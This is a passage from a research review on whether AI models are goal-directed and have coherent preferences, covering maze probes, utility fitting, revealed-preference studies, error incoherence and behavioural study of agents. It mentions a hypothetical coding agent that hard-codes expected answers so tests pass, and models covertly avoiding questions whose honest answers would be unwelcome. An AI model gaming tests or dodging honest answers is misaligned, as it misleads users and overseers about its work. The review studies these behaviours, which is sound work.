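The researchers then used probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract specific information from a model's internal activity. They recorded this activity just before and just after the model's written reasoning. One probe took the activity and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. The researchers repeated this for every square to produce a map.

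Before the reasoning began, the best probe identified roughly 70% of squares correctly. Its map was imprecise, especially for walls, but even in the largest mazes it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, did much worse. After the reasoning, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model no longer needed the whole map once it had chosen a move.

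Arghal and colleagues used these maps to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. They conclude that many failures came from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline, because some wrong moves would be right on any inaccurate map. Overall, the model's moves agreed better with the real maze than with the decoded map. The researchers got closer agreement by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

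Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from the model's activity. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% before it and 25% for a random guess. Longer sequences were easier to predict before the reasoning, when the probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model's activity therefore contains some information about its future moves, but far from a complete plan.

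A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing activity at a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity at every layer at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it outputs its move. These results are preliminary, and they are weaker evidence that the model uses the map than the Othello experiment provided, in which altering the model's internal board changed its behaviour.

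The mazes were also unusually simple because the model could see every square. When the researchers hid distant squares, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for known dead ends, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, kept retracing its steps. The researchers left this version out because they couldn't tell whether such failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

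### Whether a probe can find a goal

An early attempt to read goal-directedness itself from a model's activity came from *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Its definition compares two ways in which a policy might have come about:

G(π) = P(π | someone chose a random goal and planned for it) ÷ P(π | someone chose a policy at random)

The researchers trained classifiers to estimate this ratio in simulated worlds with ten states. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, since policies that plan for a goal tend to keep moving and leave more options open.

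The researchers needed a different method for language models, because nobody can list all the policies such a model might have. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some versions feedback on every fragment of an answer and others feedback on only one random fragment. They reasoned that sparse feedback resembles a reward for reaching a distant goal. A classifier could tell from the models' internal activity which kind of feedback they had received, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. It placed models that received feedback on ten fragments between these two groups. But the experiment doesn't establish that sparse feedback made a model more goal-directed, because the classifier may have detected only a trace of the training method.

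Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. A classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned. They explain that networks can achieve the same goal in so many different ways that the weights show no common pattern.

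This result is at most a weak objection to probes that read activity. Networks trained separately can do the same calculation with their parts in a different order, so a number in a given position may mean something different in each network. But Arghal and colleagues looked at a single model, in which each position keeps its role from one maze to the next. The versions of LLaMA-2-7B all started from the same model, so their parts were probably in mostly the same order too. The test is a good reason not to expect a probe trained on one model to work on an unrelated one.

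Two of Rajcic and Søgaard's other arguments do apply to activity. The first is that what makes cheese a mouse's goal is partly outside the mouse. The mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, and a probe would then detect "yellow" and miss the cheese. The second cites a study of real mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain cells that track an animal's progress through a task rather than any particular goal. If AI systems work in a similar way, a search for a stored goal could fail even in a system that reliably reaches its goal.

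A more basic limit is that the maze probes detect where the goal square is and which moves come next, and a model told to avoid that square would need much the same information. To find the goal itself, researchers could give the model the same maze with opposite instructions, look for activity that differs between the two runs, and swap that activity to see whether the model's behavior reverses. The replacement experiments suggest that they would have to swap activity at many layers at once.

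## Whether AI systems have stable preferences

If a coding agent prefers correct totals to passing tests, a reviewer can use that preference to predict what it will do with a program it has never seen only if the preference stays the same from one job to the next. The prediction fails if the agent's choice depends on which option the user mentions first. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that trust also depends on stability, because people can't rely on an agent, human or artificial, if they can't infer anything about its choices in one situation from its choices in a similar one.

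A preference here is only a disposition to choose one option over another. Researchers can study it without deciding whether a system feels anything, or whether the preference belongs to the model or to a character it plays.

### Transitivity and cycles

Suppose an agent can pick between jobs two at a time. It chooses fixing a bug over writing tests, and writing tests over writing a manual. Its preferences are transitive if it also chooses the bug over the manual. If it chooses the manual over the bug, its choices form a cycle:

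bug over tests, tests over manual, manual over bug

No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to give the bug a higher number than the tests, the tests a higher number than the manual, and the manual a higher number than the bug. An observer who has seen all three choices still can't predict which job the agent will pick when all three are available.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a trading partner could also exploit cycles in an agent's preferences to extract wealth from the person the agent works for. If the agent's preferences cycle through three jobs and it would pay $1 for each swap to a job it prefers, it would spend $3 to return to the job it started with.

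A second condition is completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If preferences over a list of outcomes are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them.

An agent that flips a coin for each of the three pairs in a triple can produce eight sets of choices, and two of them are cycles. The baseline for random choice is therefore a cycle in 25% of triples.

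### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the ones likely to be most informative. The researchers asked about each selected pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

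They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

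More capable models, as measured by a general knowledge test, were more decisive and had fewer cycles, which made up less than 1% of triples in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. These models valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results, as a maximiser of expected utility would. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

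Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This ratio comes from curves in which utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives. On such curves, a moderate difference in utility can produce a very large ratio, so the ranking of countries is better supported than the figure of ten.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The low rate of cycles is strong evidence that the answers weren't random. However, the answers had no consequences, and people often say they would choose one thing and then choose another.

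### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the tasks they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They faced three kinds of choice:

- a shorter or longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures
- one of two questions, mostly from the website Quora
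- one of two work tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations

To save money, the researchers stopped the work tasks after a few hundred words, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

The models tended to avoid tedious tasks. Some tasks were mechanical, such as sorting words or writing Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. When the amount of text was the same, models usually chose the shorter version of a mechanical task more often than the shorter version of a creative one. A general tendency to save effort can't explain this difference. The gap was wider in more capable models, although the trend was uncertain among those that answered without reasoning first. Developers probably didn't want this result, since many customers use AI for mechanical work.

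Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. With 14 other features held constant, including the risk of harm, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids saying something unwelcome instead of flattering the user. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because each model labelled the questions itself, and whatever leads a model to avoid a question may also lead it to apply the label. For this feature, the results differed especially strongly from those based on the models' majority labels.

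On the Quora questions, more capable models had lower rates of cycles (a correlation of −0.67). This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues, but position bias complicates the result. On the work tasks, other things being equal, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option over the second by odds of 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1. Models that reasoned before choosing were much less biased on average.

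The researchers randomised the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would in effect choose between tasks at random, and its choices would form cycles in about 25% of triples. When Wang and colleagues excluded the most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

They argue that cycles are incoherent whatever causes them, so the full set of models gives the fairer result. They are right if a user wants to know whether a model will choose consistently. But a model with a strong position bias is quite predictable to anyone who knows the order of the options. Its cycles show that the order affects its choices more than the content of the tasks does, and the decline in cycles may partly reflect a decline in this one bias.

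### Whether a better option wins more often

A utility function can fit one list of outcomes and still fail on new ones. Ajayi and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly. For example, if a model prefers a working generator to a kayak, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the kayak.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-tier "ladder" with the original in the middle. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was a real improvement, which left 100 ladders. The researchers compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each and with the order reversed in half the trials, for a total of about 420,000 questions per model.

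Each ladder and fixed statement give a series of seven win rates. The series is strictly monotonic if the rate never falls from one tier to the next. This invented series passes:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

The next one fails, because the fifth tier won 9 of its 20 trials and the fourth won 10:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90

A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 series that pass. The table lists results for three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest. "Fit" measures how closely a curve that never reverses direction can match the win rates, where 1 is a perfect match.

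| Model | Reasoning | Strictly monotonic | Fit | Picks the better of two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 25.3% | 0.853 | 95.8% |
| Nano | On | 58.2% | 0.928 | 98.5% |
| Mini | Off | 54.1% | 0.932 | 98.4% |
| Mini | On | 74.3% | 0.962 | 99.2% |
| Standard | Off | 41.3% | 0.880 | 99.0% |
| Standard | On | 58.6% | 0.914 | 99.4% |

Reasoning helped Nano, Mini and Standard, and Nano with reasoning beat Standard without it. Larger models did not always do better, since Mini beat Standard both with and without reasoning. The 16 model configurations averaged 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small ones more coherent, but they did not test this.

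The last column shows that models nearly always recognised the better tier when they saw two tiers side by side, so the failures weren't simply due to confusion about which tier was better. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers tier five to tier four, tier four to the kayak, and the kayak to tier five.

The test is strict, however, because one small dip in a series of six steps is enough to fail it. If a model got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of its series would pass, which is roughly Mini's score with reasoning. The loss of one trial in twenty also counts the same as a complete reversal. Random variation probably explains only some of the dips, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers much less variable.

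Less strict measures give more favourable results. The average fit was 0.932, and 77.2% of the series had a statistically reliable trend across the tiers. Ajayi and colleagues also predicted held-out choices using a formula based on the tier and the fixed statement. When they compared a trial that the ladder option won with one that it lost, the formula gave the higher probability to the winning trial 91.8% of the time. This fell to 66.4% when the tiers were shuffled. The models clearly respond to improvements, but not reliably at every step.

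The strict test is too lenient in one respect. A series of seven identical win rates passes, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100%. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was notably flat. Turning reasoning on raised the share of GPT-5.4's series that passed the strict test but lowered the share with a reliable trend. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves. A flat curve can be sensible, for instance if even the worst generator is better than the alternative, but it is weak evidence that a model tracks small improvements.

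The differences between topics are less certain. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species and 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because training text contains more disagreement about religion. But only four ladders concerned life and species and one concerned religion, so the wording of a single ladder could account for much of the gap.

### Choices that depend on beliefs

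Many real choices depend on what an agent believes as well as what it prefers. A doctor who orders treatment may think a disease is likely, or think it unlikely but very dangerous to miss. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated beliefs from preferences in medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants.

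Researchers first asked a model for the probability that a patient had a medical condition. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained its choices. A rational agent with the same beliefs and penalties would always choose the option with the lowest expected penalty.

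In an invented example, a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 4 and a deferral costs 0.5:

| Probability of disease | Expected cost of diagnosing | Of ruling out | Of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

If a model with these costs gives a probability of 0.6 and then rules the disease out, its choice doesn't fit its own belief.

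The models' choices matched those of the rational agent in 61% to 82% of cases. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored highest, at 82.2%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 74.6%. These figures are moderately good evidence of consistent goals. But in some conditions the models almost always deferred, and it is easy to find costs that explain making the same choice every time.

The models described their own preferences poorly. When Yamin and colleagues replaced the estimated costs with those the models reported, the match fell to between 24% and 58%. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its choices in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough, and sometimes moved them the wrong way.

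Preferences also changed with the wording of the request. When the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the model behaved as if deferring carried a larger penalty. A rational agent would not have changed its choice, because the estimate gave it no new information. With the estimate in the prompt, GPT-5 with high reasoning matched a rational agent in every case, but one with different penalties from before. Its preferences were therefore consistent within each form of the question but not across the two.

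Buchanan and Foster found a similar mixture in financial choices. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and all twelve avoided risk to some extent. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. This mattered mainly when the model was nearly indifferent, because a small shift could then reverse its choice. If the same is true of other choices, it might explain some of the dips on the ladders, where neighbouring tiers are close in value.

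### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether a system that fails a task fails in the same way each time. A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of error repeatedly. A system that acts erratically, which they call a hot mess, should make different errors. They divide error into two parts:

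error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is its "error-incoherence". Suppose that the correct price of a basket is $10, and three agents price it many times:

| Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
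|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $12 | $12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| $8 or $12, equally often | $10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| $10 or $12, equally often | $11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The experiments used reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The models answered questions about science and AI safety, and repaired software. Hägele and colleagues usually ran each task at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, and for software, they recorded which tests each repair passed.

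Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the error. For example, if error fell from 8 (half of it variance) to 1 (nine tenths of it variance), error-incoherence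 would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, even though both bias and variance had fallen.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the blogger RobertM's central criticisms is that a nearly perfect model can have very high error-incoherence, while a broken model that always gives the same answer has none. He also argues that bias can come from a lack of ability instead of a wrong goal, and that the original announcement exaggerated the results for model size. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for the announcement and corrected it. He agreed that the relationship between error-incoherence and model size is complex but called the result for task length "extremely robust". The revised announcement by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent.

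*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the interpretation of the task-length result. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answers to a multiple-choice question than a short one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model answered them. This objection is reasonable for multiple-choice questions but applies less easily to the software repairs, which had no list of answers to justify. Even there, though, the long attempts may be the ones that ran into unusual trouble.

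Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The experiments support this only weakly, because neither consistent nor inconsistent errors show by themselves whether a model has a goal. A model that always gives the wrong capital of Australia makes a consistent error, but it may have learned a false fact. Inconsistent results can also come from a stable preference, as when a mouse on ice always wants cheese but slides to different places. All the tasks also had correct answers or intended results, so the experiments couldn't measure whether a model had a hidden goal.

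### Which disagreements remain

The word "coherence" has several meanings in these studies, and a system can be coherent in one sense and not in another.

| Meaning | What a coherent system does | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | Ranks options without contradiction | Fewer cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' study; in Wang and colleagues' study, fewer for questions but unclear for work tasks |
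| Order kept under graded change | Never chooses an option less often after it improves | No consistent effect of size in Ajayi and colleagues' study |
| Choices that fit beliefs | Chooses as a rational agent with the same beliefs would | Too few models to tell in Yamin and colleagues' study |
| Low error-incoherence | Makes the same errors each time it repeats a task | Mixed in Hägele and colleagues' study |

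Much of the apparent conflict over how coherent models are comes from mixing these meanings. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles among random triples from a varied list, where most outcomes differ widely in value. Ajayi and colleagues tested outcomes close in value, where contradictions are much more likely, and counted a whole seven-tier ladder as failed if it had a single dip. A model can therefore have cycles in fewer than 1% of random triples and still fail a quarter of its ladders.

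The two findings about reasoning are also compatible, because Ajayi and colleagues turned reasoning on and off for the same questions, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared attempts that happened to be long or short. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in most of them. High error-incoherence is also consistent with the evidence for stable rankings, because it is measured against a correct answer, and a question such as whether a parrot is better than a kayak has none.

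Researchers still disagree about whether greater capability makes preferences more orderly. The weakest models have more cyclic preferences than the strongest, and position bias probably explains part of this. Among current models, the ladder results are good evidence that a larger model isn't necessarily more consistent about small differences, though they cover several sizes of only one model family.

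How far these rankings guide what a system does is also unresolved. Wang and colleagues showed that models choose some tasks over others when they have to carry them out, but Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better for causes they ranked highly. A more direct test would have a model choose repeatedly between two real tasks, such as writing ten metaphors and sorting a list of words, while the list grows from 10 words to 70. If the model's aversion to tedium is stable, it should choose sorting less often as the list grows.

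## Studying machines as behavioural scientists study animals

The researchers who measured preferences decided beforehand which options a model would see. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, often begin by watching what an animal does when nobody has set it a task. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar science of intelligent machines, which would treat them as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology" and not only as products of engineering. The paper traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who asked in 1969 whether there could be a science of artificial objects, as there is of natural ones.

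Rahwan and colleagues complained that the people who studied machines were mostly the people who built them. An engineer checks that a driverless car copes with bad weather, while a behavioural scientist would also ask how aggressively it overtakes and how it divides risk between passengers and pedestrians. Rahwan and colleagues apply the term "AI agent" to any algorithm that makes decisions, however simple, but add that studying its behaviour doesn't imply that it has agency of its own or bears moral responsibility. Similarly, it is useful to know when dogs bite, even though the owner is responsible if a dog bites someone.

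Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, explain why testing performance isn't enough. Suppose two coding agents fix a bug and both pass every test. One has found the fault, while the other has written the expected answers for the failing cases into the code. In general, a measure of success M can't identify a property φ, such as an agent's strategy, if there are two policies for which

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂)

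A behavioural test adds a measurement that does differ between the two, such as the size of the edit or whether the code handles cases that its tests didn't include.

### Four questions about one habit

Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, argued in 1963 that a full explanation of an animal's behaviour has to answer four questions. Rahwan and colleagues adapted them to machines:

| Question | For a bird's song | For a machine's behaviour |
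|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What sets off the song, and how the bird's body produces it | Which inputs trigger the behaviour, and which calculations produce it |
| Development | How a young bird learns the song | How design, training or experience gave this machine the behaviour |
| Function | How singing helps the bird to survive and breed | What the behaviour does for users or companies that makes them keep or copy it |
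| Evolution | How the song descends from the calls of the bird's ancestors | What the machine inherited from earlier machines and earlier decisions |

The answers don't compete with one another. A bird may sing because it learned to and also because its ancestors sang.

Each question has an answer for one strange habit of OpenAI's models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was hard to miss by the time OpenAI staff tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent.

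The mechanism began with ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this setting, but they contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions, on average, as other responses.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, looked for the mechanism inside much smaller models. They trained copies of a model to mention goblins, each under different standing instructions, then replaced part of each copy's internal activity with activity from the untrained model. In copies that mentioned goblins mainly under the instructions they had trained with, replacing the activity at those instructions greatly reduced the habit. Another copy, trained as "a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins under many different instructions, and its habit depended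 on activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The same habit can therefore have different mechanisms, and the one in GPT-5.5 might be either of these or another.

The habit developed through training. One of OpenAI's reward signals was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The model received this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. In the small models, Zhao, Wu and colleagues found that a habit generally spread further if the model learned it under instructions that left its internal activity close to its default state. Across 120 trained models and four habits, distance from that state correlated with how little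 the habit spread, at 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

The goblins themselves probably had no function, but they came with playfulness, which did have one because it was what the Nerdy setting offered. They also did little harm at first. OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless, even charming, and none of its usual tests flagged a problem. This answer about function is the least certain of the four because OpenAI published no figures on whether users liked the goblins.

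Evolution explains why GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did. Developers often train models on text that earlier models wrote, and OpenAI found many examples containing these words in GPT-5.5's training data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared unusually often. Rahwan and colleagues compare this kind of inheritance to the human hand, whose structure comes from a fish's fin although its function is different.

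OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction changed only what triggered the creature talk, and OpenAI published a command that deletes it for users who want the behaviour back.

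### Watching single agents

Researchers can study machine behaviour at three scales: single machines, groups of machines, and people and machines together. At the smallest scale, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (*Is this machine playing?*, 2026) put 13 copies of a coding agent on separate copies of a simulated island, each with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw things. Software started each agent with the word "Begin" and told it to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour for 30 hours, the island reset and the agent lost its conversation but kept its notes.

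The researchers watched recordings and drew up an ethogram, a catalogue of an animal's behaviours. The agents built towers, climbed hills, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and tested the island's physics. Although they all started in the same way, they developed different habits. Agent 12 drew a figure with the cubes in 25 consecutive sessions and never went onto a raised platform. The agents did have some direction, because a file in their workspace described them as curious and easily bored.

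In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for stable traits in published records of agents at work. They collected 345,667 runs and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. They started with 318 features, such as how often an agent planned or which kinds of words it used, and kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. They then reduced these to six traits, including planfulness and talkativeness.

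The traits' stability is unsurprising, since the researchers had discarded the unstable features. The traits hardly matched what models reported about themselves in personality questionnaires, which is a more useful result because it gives a good reason to watch agents instead of asking them. For example, a model's self-reported extraversion had a correlation of only 0.07 with how energetic its language was.

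### Societies of agents

Groups can behave in ways that nobody would predict from one member. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices suddenly collapse.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, studied a society of 50 agents, each with a fixed personality and a memory it wrote itself. The agents had no goals. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and they chose whom to contact. The researchers ran the experiment ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total.

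In every run, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs, defined as pairs in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Some pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. Similarity in personality barely predicted which pairs would last. Pairs in which both agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions when they first met formed lasting bonds at 1.24 times the usual rate.

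The researchers also swapped memories between agents. In tests outside the running world, an agent given another's memories moved about 60% of the way towards behaving like that other agent. Swapping their personality descriptions had nearly as large an effect.

The study's great strength is that it ran the whole history ten times, because a single run can't distinguish a regular pattern from an accident. Of 37 measurements of the society, 32 were stable across the runs. But the main setup was the only one in which particular pairs formed again more often than sociability would explain, and the effect of first meetings disappeared when the agents ran on Llama 4 Scout. These findings are therefore about one population of agents and may not hold for agents in general.

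Researchers can also observe agents in the field. Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in January 2026. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) uses an archive that records the site without posting or intervening, much as an ethologist watches animals from a hide. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others.

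*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts on Moltbook received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the agents' posting is social or only looks that way. Counting posts and votes can't settle this. Each agent also has a human operator whose instructions don't appear on the site, so an apparent norm among agents may partly reflect those instructions.

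Experimenters who change a live system can also struggle to tell what caused a change in behaviour. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) ran continuously with access to the outside world, but at first they mostly reacted to messages and started little on their own. Their instructions described them as personal assistants with no independent goals. The researchers removed the ban on independent goals and the habit of staying silent when idle, told the agents that they were "artificial life", and relabelled the speakers in their transcripts. Because several things changed together while other agents were joining, the researchers use the dates of these changes only to mark time, not as evidence of cause.

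### People and machines together

*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) argues that nobody can deduce how a mixed group of people and machines will behave from the behaviour of only the people or only the machines. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands gives a small example: people's judgement got worse as the agent made more requests. The measurements of how closely people supervise coding agents also concern the behaviour of mixed groups.

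For *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026), researchers read posts on Moltbook and similar sites every day for a month while running agents of their own, a method anthropologists call participant observation. From their notes they drew four themes: how agents share knowledge, how they organise their memories, breaches of trust, and whether the sites can last. They also collected public data on 167,963 registered agents, 23,980 posts and 232,813 comments. On these figures, at least 85% of the registered agents can't have written a post, so the number of accounts greatly overstates the size of the active community. One person coded all the notes, and the study was meant to suggest questions for later research, not to test hypotheses.

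Experiments offer firmer evidence about why people treat machines as they do. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) reviews studies in which people cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with another person because they thought exploiting a machine was acceptable. Making the machine kinder would not solve this lack of cooperation and might make the machine easier to exploit.

### Whether the comparison with animals holds up

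Researchers can open, copy and alter a machine far more easily than an animal, but observing it from outside is still useful. Rahwan argues in Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline* that complex systems are hard to understand from the inside. Just as we can't certify that a person is good by scanning their brain, we often can't certify that an AI system is ethical by reading its code. Cherep and colleagues propose that some researchers use behavioural tests to find patterns and others work out how the model produces them. The goblin investigation roughly followed this order, since users and staff noticed the creatures before anyone traced them to the reward.

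Behavioural research also works better on machines because researchers can copy them and remove a single lesson, which they can't do with a crow. One agent's notes described how to make new cubes by throwing the rock hard enough. When Cloos and colleagues removed every mention of this technique, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks didn't change. Removing a false belief from another agent's notes helped it build taller towers. The objection is a good reason to look inside machines whenever possible, but Tinbergen's questions already include mechanism, and inspecting a finished model doesn't explain why a company kept one of the model's habits.

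A harder problem is that companies often replace a model before researchers have finished studying it. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* found that newer models plan more than older ones and use less energetic language, so a description of one model can fail to fit its successor. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a simulated society that runs for weeks, warns that nobody can repeat the study exactly once companies withdraw the models it used.

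Biologists would still learn from a species that changed every few months, because they could watch it evolve. OpenAI could see that the goblins were inherited only because it compared successive models. Researchers can also keep copies of models whose weights are public, as Alisch and colleagues could with the Qwen model that ran their main society. The methods and the comparisons between generations therefore remain useful, but a precise figure about one commercial model may be out of date by the time it is published.

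The most serious practical obstacle is that developers control access to their systems. Anyone could count goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but only OpenAI could examine the reward and the training data, so outsiders had no direct way to answer the questions about development and evolution. Rahwan and colleagues add that researchers who set up fake accounts to test a service may break its terms of use, and could face lawsuits or possibly criminal charges. Researchers can partly get around the lack of access by using public archives and small open models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues showed how a habit like mentioning goblins can spread, but they did not show that it spread that way in GPT-5.5.

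The vocabulary of animal behaviour can mislead when applied to AI agents. When automatically instructed to continue, agents on the island sometimes replied with a single full stop and did nothing. Cloos and colleagues labelled this "resting", partly because the agents often described it as a break. A simpler description is that the software required a reply and the agent had no further action to take. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule for such cases, proposed over a century ago, is that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one explains what it does.

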